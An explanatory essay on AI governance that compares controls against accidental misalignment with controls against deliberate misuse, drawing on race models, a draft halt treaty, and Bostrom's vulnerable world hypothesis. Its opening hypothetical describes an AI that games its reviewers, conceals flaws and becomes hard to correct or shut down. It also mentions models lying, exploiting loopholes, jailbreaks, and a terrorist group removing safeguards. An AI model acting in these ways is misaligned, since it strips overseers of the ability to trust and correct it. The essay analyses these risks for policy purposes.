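# Accidental misalignment and deliberate misuse of AI: the controls each danger requires, and which controls cover both

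## What are the two dangers, and what can a regime do about them?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause severe harm in two main ways. A well-meaning developer could build a system with the wrong goals, or people who mean harm could get hold of a system that works as its designers intended. Governments have discussed the two dangers together since at least 2023, when more than 20 nations, including the United States and China, acknowledged both at a summit in the United Kingdom (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). In July 2026 Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, warned that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Business Standard (2026).

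The danger that AI systems will have the wrong goals and the danger that malicious people will use them are often mentioned together, but they suggest different controls. The first draws attention to the companies that build the most capable systems, and the second to everyone those systems might reach.

In the first of two imagined cases, a careful company trains a new system, tests it, finds nothing wrong and sets it to work on the company's own research. The staff meant to teach it to do sound research, but it learned to produce results that reviewers approve of, which is nearly the same thing as long as the reviewers can spot bad work. Once the system is better at the work than its reviewers, it begins to conceal flaws. By the time anyone notices, it runs so much of the company's computing that the staff cannot easily correct it or shut it down.

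In a case of deliberate misuse, a terrorist group obtains an AI system that follows instructions accurately. The group removes the restrictions that made the system refuse dangerous requests, then asks it for help producing and spreading a pathogen, and it gives useful advice.

### Misalignment, loss of control and misuse

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. A modern system learns its behaviour from examples and feedback, and nobody can fully predict what it will learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. Developers may train a system towards an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, training on people's ratings of its answers taught a system to persuade the raters that it was right, without making it right more often. The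 system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

Some researchers use "misalignment" more narrowly. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reserve it for cases in which the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, though they take "knowingly" very broadly. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, here a system that matches very skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.) They call other errors mistakes, such as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They expect testing and gradual release to keep most mistakes from becoming disasters, because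 no adversary is trying to defeat the tests. A system whose wrong answers are good enough to survive scrutiny is a harder problem, and the careful company faces that one.

Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is the severe outcome of misalignment. Bengio and Clare's report lists three conditions for it. The system must have abilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Misalignment provides only the propensity, so a misaligned system with weak abilities or little access may do only minor damage. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. For instance, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds the scenarios only weakly plausible but still supports continued monitoring.

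Misuse means that a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. This definition covers both a criminal who tricks a chatbot and a government that builds a system to attack its neighbours. Shah and Irpan's team add that the harm must go against the developer's wishes, which excludes the government. Some people do want to cause extreme harm. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people in an attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted to bring about the end of the world (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*).

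The two dangers depend on nearly opposite properties of an AI system, since the terrorist group needs the reliability that the careful company failed to achieve. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that catastrophic misuse seems to require a system that is at least fairly well aligned, because people cannot carry out a plan with a machine they cannot steer.

Calling the careful company "well-intentioned" means only that the danger can arise without malice. The company may still be to blame, for example if its managers hurried or ignored a warning. Commenters on the online forum LessWrong, responding to the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), disagreed about whether "accident" is the right word for such negligence. One placed negligent but unintended disasters somewhere between accident and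 misuse. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Misalignment is one of the harms that policy researchers call accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe accident risks as harms from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, and misuse risks as people using AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice. This was already the usual way to divide AI risks, but they thought it left out a good deal and proposed a third category.

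Structural risks arise when a technology changes the situation in which people act, so that harm can follow even if nothing malfunctions and nobody misuses it. An example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which, on one prominent but contested interpretation, helped turn a crisis into a general war.

The categories matter because each suggests a different remedy. Preventing misuse means changing the malicious person's motives, incentives or access, while preventing accidents means making the engineer more patient, competent or cautious. On the structural view, changing any one person's behaviour would barely change the risk, so the remedy has to alter everyone's incentives at once.

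Zwetsloot and Dafoe show how easily a structural cause can be mistaken for an accident. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. The company's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the project at the time. More or better engineers might have helped somewhat, but they would have faced the same pressure.

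*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) applies the three categories to relations between states. Its examples of accidents are self-driving car collisions today and misaligned, power-seeking AI in the future. Its examples of misuse are election interference today and AI-enabled bioweapons in the future, and its future structural risks include war and monopoly. Others divide the risks differently. Hendrycks et al., for example, separate accidents inside organisations, such as a leaked model, from "rogue AIs" that escape human control. Some dangers fit no category cleanly, but accident and misuse are enough to start with, as long as we remember that structural pressures affect both. Competition can push a careful developer to shorten its tests, and can push a firm or a state to let a dangerous system spread.

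### How developers build AI systems, and how the systems spread

A regime's options depend on how companies make these systems. The main physical input is compute, the specialised chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. In the first and most expensive stage of training, a developer feeds a model enormous amounts of text, images or other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Further training shapes the model for particular uses and teaches it to refuse some requests. Bengio, Clare and their co-authors put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

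Few can pay that. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and that companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The leading developers, also called the frontier, are the few companies or state projects that build the most capable systems at a given time.

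Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, and running it takes far less computing power than training it did. Emery-Xu and his co-authors put the cost of a single use as low as a few cents. Many more people could therefore run a powerful system than could build one, so rules about use may have to cover millions of people, compared with a handful of organisations for rules about training.

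How many people can actually use a model, and how freely, depends on the developer's choice of access:

- Use inside the company. The developer runs the model for its own work, before release or without any release.
- Access through the company's service. Customers send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. The weights stay with the company, which can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and correct a fault for everyone at once.
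- Open-weight release. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers.

An open-weight model has benefits, especially for researchers and poorer countries that could never afford to train one. But once the developer releases the weights, it loses control of the model. Users can undo the safeguards with a little further training, and nobody can monitor what they do or recall the copies.

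Weights can also get out without the developer's consent. A thief who copies them gains much the same freedom as someone who downloads an open-weight model, possibly with a more capable system. Bengio and Clare's report cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Developers can also copy some of a model's skill without having its weights. In a process called distillation, they cheaply transfer some of a stronger model's skill to a new model by training it on the stronger model's answers.

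Use inside the company is the hardest of the three for an outsider to see. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out where safety research should go, notes that developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work. One of its priorities is infrastructure that would notify outside authorities when internal use crosses a regulatory threshold. This is directly relevant to the careful company, whose trouble began before it had any customers. The terrorist group, by contrast, could do nothing until it had access to a system.

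### Four questions for any regime

A regime is a set of national or international rules together with the means of checking and enforcing them. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager sort regimes by who enforces them (professional bodies, states or international organisations) and by the stage at which they act. To compare regimes against the two dangers, it helps to ask at what stage a regime acts, as they do, and also whom it binds, what it must observe and how long it must last.

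An AI regime could restrain those outside the leading group or the leaders themselves. These are the two most important options for AI, and nuclear arms control has examples of both. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrains states without nuclear weapons, which promise not to develop them and accept inspections. The START treaties restrained the United States and Russia, which already had nuclear weapons.

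Emery-Xu's group distinguish three stages at which a regime can act. It can limit what anyone may research or build (development), who may obtain the technology or the means to make it (spread), and what people may do with it (use). They observe that those who most fear a technology tend to favour acting early, since later rules can still be added. But early action also restricts a technology before anyone knows what good it might have done.

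Whether an agreement worked has often depended on verification, the ways its parties check that the others comply. Under START I, inspectors were present around the clock at certain facilities. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and Wasil's team recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed the work. For AI, compute is the easiest thing to monitor. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, and the largest training runs need a great many of them. But monitoring compute reveals much less about what a company does with a trained model, and almost nothing about a small group running a downloaded model on its own machines.

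How long a regime must last depends on which danger it addresses. A regime against misalignment could in principle end when developers can show that their systems have the goals they intended. It would then resemble the moratorium on research into recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists combine from different sources), which its organisers always meant to be temporary. The moratorium was followed by a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, in California, where biologists agreed on safety measures for the research. A regime against misuse looks more like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, which have no natural end because no safety measure would make it fine for everyone to have a bomb. Somebody will always want to do harm, so the regime would have to last until other defences, such as better protection against disease and cyberattack, were strong enough to replace it.

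Much of the debate over AI policy concerns two sets of measures. The first, binding the frontier, limits what the leading developers may train, run or research. Its strictest form is a halt, an internationally agreed stop to training or research beyond a set limit. The second, denial or nonproliferation, aims to keep powerful AI, and the means to build it, from everyone outside an approved group. Examples include export controls on chips and secure storage of model weights. Denial can leave the approved group almost entirely free, which makes it easier for powerful states to accept, but by itself it does nothing about what that group might build by accident.

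The two packages of controls partly overlap, since a government that tracks large stocks of chips can use the records against either danger. Roughly speaking, though, the four questions have different answers for each danger.

| Question | Misalignment | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Whom must the regime bind? | The leading developers, including state projects | Everyone outside the approved group, plus those who could sell, publish or leak to them |
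| At which stage must it act? | Development, including use inside the company | Spread, with limits on use as a second barrier |
| What must it observe? | Large training runs, research and internal use | Chip sales, the security of model weights, and customers' requests |
| How long must it last? | Until developers can show that their systems have the intended goals | Until other defences can cope with what malicious users could do |

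## Why would accidental misalignment call for limits on the leading developers themselves?

The careful company imagined earlier had no malicious customers and lost nothing to thieves, yet it ended up with a system that its staff could not easily correct. Rules about outsiders would not have helped it. The argument for binding the frontier generalises from this case:

1. The most capable AI systems carry the risk of loss of control.
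2. The developers of those systems cannot reliably tell whether a system is misaligned.
3. Competition pushes even careful developers to cut back on safety.
4. Chip export controls, secure storage of weights and screening of users therefore leave the source of the danger untouched.

People dispute every step, and the strength of the case depends on how well each one survives.

### The most capable systems carry the risk

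A misaligned system can do lasting damage only if it can get around the people who try to stop it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base their case for a halt on this point in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think humanity could probably survive catastrophes in which AI remains a tool, including wars, engineered diseases and AI-assisted police states, but could not recover from a system able to take power from people permanently.

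The leading developers are the most likely to build such a system first. They have the most compute, and many of them openly aim to surpass humans at every cognitive task. They may also be the first to hand AI research over to AI systems, a step that Scher's team thinks could produce vastly superhuman systems within months or a few years.

Limits on today's leading developers would also have to cover whoever catches up with them. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, according to an estimate the MIRI team rely on, so many others will later be able to build a system that only the richest company can build now.

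### Developers cannot reliably tell whether a system is misaligned

Engineers who find a fault in ordinary software can look for the line of code that caused it. They cannot do this with a large AI model, whose behavior depends on hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights set by training. Researchers can only sometimes link patterns in these weights to particular inputs or outputs. Scher and colleagues conclude that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a given choice or what it would do in a situation unlike its training. Nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give a model a chosen goal, either.

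Their evidence is that developers have not solved easier problems. Users can still find prompts that make leading models produce what their developers try to prevent. Despite their developers' best efforts, models also lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks. This evidence is indirect. Developers and outside testers discovered these faults, so testing evidently catches some misbehaviour. Testing is less likely to catch a system that conceals its flaws, as the careful company's system did, so the developer may learn very little from a clean result.

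One objection is that serious misalignment is unlikely. In a 2023 survey of people who had published at top AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and the question covered misuse as well as misalignment. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance would be intolerable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far less likely and far less deadly accidents. But these probabilities are opinions that can't be checked against past cases, and someone who puts the danger at one in a million can accept the argument about opaque weights and still reject a halt.

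Others think that misalignment is correctable. Developers already fix many faults after release, and they could use AI systems to do the research needed to align stronger ones. OpenAI set up a team to do this but later disbanded it, and Anthropic has made the approach a focus of its alignment research. The MIRI team doubts that the approach will work in time. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while systems strong enough to solve it would already be dangerous. The early systems might also be misaligned themselves, and then people would have to get useful work from them without being able to trust it. The plan may still work, but the developer, like the careful company, would be relying on research whose quality it may not be able to judge.

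### Competition pushes careful developers to cut safety

Suppose a company suspects a problem with its next system and could delay it for six months to investigate. If a rival is three months behind, that rival would take the lead during the delay, and it may be no more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this reasoning.

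In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The smaller *μ* is, the more a team can gain by cutting corners, relative to the advantage it gets from skill.

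A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams do not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams have settled on the same safety level, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount *ε*. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. On the other hand, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now riskier by *ε*, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

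*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the formula gives *s* = 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5. Whichever team wins, the chance of disaster is 50%, although neither team wants one. A third team would lower safety to one third and raise the chance of disaster to 67%.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. Suppose the two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. If each knows only its own capability *x*, the equilibrium safety level is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is *x*/2. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the weaker one 0.3, and the stronger team wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

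If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap between the teams divided by *e*, so it is only 0.2. The leader cannot go higher without risking defeat. At 0.2 its score is 0.6, which the weaker team could match only by taking no precautions. If the leader raised its safety to 0.3, its score would fall to 0.5. The weaker team could then win with a safety level just under 0.1, and it would prefer that small chance of success to certain defeat.

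| What the two teams know | Chance of disaster at *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster at *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 60% | 47% |
| Both capabilities | 80% | 60% |

The 80% reflects how closely matched these teams are. Against a rival whose capability was 0.3, the same leader could choose a safety level of 0.5. Averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, the chance of disaster at *e* = 1 is two thirds, whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams' capabilities.

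Armstrong and colleagues conclude that building trust between teams or merging them makes the race safer in most circumstances. Teams that trust one another could agree to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow. Such an agreement has to include every serious contender, because a team that becomes more careful alone may lose to one that has not.

The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real companies. The model also assumes that each team knows exactly how safe its system is, but real developers do not. A developer that mistakes a dangerous system for a safe one could cause a disaster without knowingly cutting corners.

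Toby Ord's unpublished paper *AI races* uses another simple model to argue that companies are unlikely to race down to very low safety, because every company would prefer some other arrangement, such as choosing at random which of them drops out or enforcing an agreement to publish safety research. This is a reason to doubt the bleakest results of the 2013 model. But these arrangements also bind the leading developers, and somebody would have to enforce them.

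Companies seem to feel the competitive pressure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development in a discussion at the 2026 World Economic Forum, but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

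### Could careful companies regulate themselves?

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves without a law requiring it. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a colleague, Louis Turner, not to publish the idea for a plutonium bomb, which might have helped Germany. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such professional norms can influence what AI researchers build and publish. These norms work best when the profession agrees on what to prevent and when breaking them brings no great profit or military advantage.

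Advanced AI fits those conditions badly. A 2017 AI conference at Asilomar, modeled on the biologists' 1975 meeting, produced principles but no concrete measures to contain the risks. After ChatGPT's success, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepts in its language models. Google and Microsoft have both dismissed members of their AI ethics teams as competition has grown. These episodes suggest that competition weakens companies' good intentions, though they do not prove that either company released a dangerous system. National rules are stronger because courts can enforce them, but a government may relax its rules if it fears that another country's companies will overtake its own.

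### What controls on outsiders leave untouched

Chip export controls deny compute to foreign rivals, but the careful company already has its chips. Secure storage and user screening guard against thieves and malicious customers, neither of whom caused the company's accidental misalignment. Denying others access might still reduce the number of teams in the race, which lowers the risk in most versions of Armstrong's model. But it doesn't help the remaining teams find out whether their systems are misaligned.

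Whether denial alone is enough depends on how the risk changes as AI improves. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a future in which developers learn to align some class of systems. If more powerful systems outside that class offered only modest advantages, the leaders would have little reason to build them, and denial alone could keep the world fairly safe. Similarly, once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, an extra warhead was worth little, and the two countries could agree to reduce their arsenals. If each new AI system instead remains both more valuable and more dangerous than the last, limiting the race to a few developers only delays the accident, so the leaders themselves have to stop.

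### A draft agreement to bind the frontier

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published the most detailed plan for such limits, a draft treaty with 15 articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the limits. The drafters describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

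#### Limits on training

The draft limits the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer may use to train a model. According to the draft, limiting what a model can do would be better, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
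| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the ban's threshold. People could go on using those models. The limit is low to allow for better training methods. If the threefold yearly improvement continued, one year's progress would let a developer at the limit match what had previously taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

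They also want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once one existed, a regime would have to control everyday use as well, because the system would cost so little to run. In August 2025 they judged that existing systems could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence themselves. That judgement may not last, because developers already automate much of their own work.

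#### Chips and inspections

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to sit in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. They would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so secret large-scale training would be impractical on a cluster just below the limit. Governments would have 120 days to find and register the larger clusters. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work.

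Inspectors would then check how operators were using the chips. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training requires much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not establish what a facility was doing, its operators would have to switch off the chips.

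Chips are harder to find at small sites than at large ones. The drafters expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think that those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to locate. Chip manufacturing is easier to monitor because the Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced lithography machines and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of the leading chips.

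A government could also request an inspection of a suspected secret site, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so as long as the Council consists of the United States and China, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries use their own intelligence services and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

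#### Limits on research

A cap on computation would slowly lose its effect if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. The draft would therefore restrict research on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

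To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where former AI specialists work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher's team estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds may be critical to the most advanced work. Numbers that small make monitoring conceivable, although a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers could still escape notice. The team admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The closest American precedent is a 1946 law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, and the courts have never settled whether it is constitutional.

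#### States that stay outside

A single country outside the agreement could undo it. The drafters estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next contender would probably need a couple of years. MIRI has since explained that states refusing to join the coalition would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, or to use the coalition's data centres for banned work. Members would gain access to supervised computing and technical help, and could ban imports of AI services from outsiders and forbid their own citizens to assist banned research abroad.

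If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could move from sanctions to cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. They could do the same to a member that cheated. A member leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. These threats are more credible against a small country than against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and whose compliance matters most.

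### Would major powers accept verified limits?

Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The apparent exceptions turn out to be weaker than they look:

- The Biological Weapons Convention covered weapons that nuclear states hardly needed. British analysts thought they added a "negligible" deterrent beside the hydrogen bomb.
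- The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned the placing of nuclear weapons in space, which the superpowers had largely given up on and which satellites could easily detect. It limited deployment and left development alone.
- The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that would not have changed the strategic balance. The United States withdrew in 2002, after the technology had begun to look viable.

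Scher and colleagues at MIRI point to other agreements in which major powers gave up weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 led the leading naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and START I required the United States and the Soviet Union each to retire thousands of warheads. These were real sacrifices, but the naval treaty relied mainly on declarations, and several parties violated its spirit or its terms before Japan ended it. START came after extra warheads had lost most of their value. The MIRI team themselves say that precedents show a measure is possible, not that it will work.

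The stronger reply is that states may not want superintelligence the way they want a bomb, which the government that builds it can usually expect to control. If leaders believed that an uncontrollable AI would destroy the country that built it and everyone else, cheating would no longer offer an advantage, and they would not need a substitute. Finke notes that fear of nuclear war helped persuade many states to accept inspections they might otherwise have found too intrusive. However, those inspections mostly bind countries without nuclear weapons, and the MIRI team acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. The plan depends on a few leaders changing their beliefs, which no institution can guarantee.

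Emery-Xu and colleagues expect limits to be easier to negotiate while companies lead AI development, because governments can inspect a company more readily than a rival's military. They also expect agreement to become harder once one country has a large lead to give up.

Limits could make a race more dangerous. Holding back the leaders may let more competitors catch up, and any that cheated or left would then be racing against close rivals. In Armstrong's model, that is when the leader can take the fewest safety precautions and still win. Scher's team accept that a country with existing chips might race ahead quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories could lengthen the warning time to a decade or more, but it would also deprive everyone of the benefits of the AI they already have.

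### When could the limits end?

The MIRI draft has no expiry date. It suggests lifting the limits once alignment researchers have years of demonstrated success and a consensus that their methods work, and governments have strong controls on misuse. It would also have a single, internationally monitored project take over further development. It says this could take decades.

Finke asks how such conditions should work in practice. He calls them relaxation conditions, because signatories would probably raise a limit on computation in stages instead of abolishing it at once. None of the eight comparable treaties he examined includes conditions for ending it once it has succeeded. Their provisions for ending mostly cover how an unhappy member can leave.

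He proposes four tests for a good relaxation condition:

- Accuracy: the condition holds only if the risks have really fallen, even when companies try to meet it on paper or opponents of AI try to prevent anyone from meeting it.
- Sovereignty: governments keep a plausible way out if their assessment changes.
- Verifiability: all signatories can agree on whether somebody has met the condition.
- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

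Finke ranks them in that order. He assumes that signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, so they are willing to give up some control. He also assumes that they expect large economic gains, so a mistaken judgement in either direction would be harmful. His ratings of the main options are qualitative.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
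|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed date for lifting the limits is easy to check, but companies could spend the final years preparing to resume training as fast as possible. An absence of incidents with today's systems is only weak evidence that stronger ones are safe. Progress in safety research and preparedness comes closest to measuring the danger, so it scores highest for accuracy, but it is hard to define. Finke cites a test by Zou and colleagues (2025), who paid people to try to make an AI system produce harmful output. In 3,000 hours, nobody succeeded on all ten test cases.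 When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have relaxed its limits too early.

That example concerns misuse. A test for misalignment would be harder to design, because the system might behave differently when it detected a test. The difficulty of telling whether a system is misaligned justifies the limits and also makes it hard to know when to lift them.

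Finke proposes imposing the limits at once and settling the exit conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. After extraordinary events, a country could withdraw with four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so signatories would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

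The two proposals differ most in what happens when governments disagree. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume training could refuse to compromise and wait for the agreement to run out. Under the MIRI draft, the limits would stay until the United States and China both agreed to raise them, so either country could prolong the halt even after most experts considered it unnecessary. Someone who mainly fears uncorrectable misalignment has reason to prefer the MIRI rule, since a halt that lasts too long can still be ended. Governments may find Finke's plan easier to sign, because they would not have to trust a rival to agree to lift the limits.

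## Why would malicious users and rogue states call for denying access to outsiders?

The terrorist group imagined earlier had an AI system that worked as its designers intended, so better design would not have stopped the attack. The case for denying access is that a few people would kill on a huge scale if they could, and threats and persuasion will not stop all of them. Governments therefore have to limit what these people can get hold of.

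### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Using it in a bomb took several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce, which is partly why only nine states have nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

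In this alternative history Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret, but he cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the US government banned research in nuclear physics, the people it dismissed would wonder what the secret was, and some would work it out. Scientists in other countries would discover it for themselves. The authorities could ban glass and seize batteries, but pieces of glass would remain for a long time. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens would destroy many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, civilisation survives through informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions for possessing the wrong materials.

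In Bostrom's terms, a Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, with the world policed and governed as weakly as it is now, the people willing to misuse it are extremely likely to devastate civilisation. He calls these people, who would act even at great cost to themselves, the "apocalyptic residual". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

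A more destructive technology can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. If the same effort could produce a germ that killed billions after a single release, one successful team would be enough to bring down civilisation, which Bostrom thinks would probably happen within a few years.

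He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. If the rate is exactly one in a million, a technology in the hands of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a 0.1% chance of reaching at least one such person. The chance rises to about 10% for 100,000 people and 63% for a million. Real access is not random. Background checks lower the odds, but people planning an attack will try harder than most to get the technology.

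Most law enforcement relies on the fear of getting caught, which has little effect on someone who expects to die in the attack. Persuasion would have to succeed with nearly everyone. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group willing to cause such a disaster, would reduce the danger by only about 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a disaster would take. Suppose the number needed could be anything from 1 to 1,000, with each tenfold step equally likely, and that 1,000 people are willing. Persuading 500 of them not to attack helps only if the number needed lies between 500 and 1,000. That range covers about 0.3 of the three tenfold steps, so the risk falls by about 10%. If the range ran up to a million and a million people were willing, halving them would reduce the risk by about 5%.

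Bostrom considers restricting the means of causing harm, such as materials and equipment, very effective against some threats and useless against others, since nobody can take away things that are already everywhere. Governments can guard uranium much more easily than glass, for example. The most capable AI models are scarce at first because few companies can afford to train them, and the case for denying access depends heavily on how long they stay scarce.

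### Why AI might put mass harm within reach

Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI could give groups like these the expertise they lacked by guiding them step by step through designing a pathogen, finding the materials to make it, and spreading it. By early 2025, some leading systems without bioweapons safeguards outscored experts on numerous virology tests.

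An AI system's high score on a test doesn't prove that a novice using it could do the laboratory work. If growing and spreading a pathogen stays difficult even for people with excellent advice, AI alone will not create a Type-1 vulnerability. Attacks on computer systems have no such barrier, because an AI system can carry out much of the work itself.

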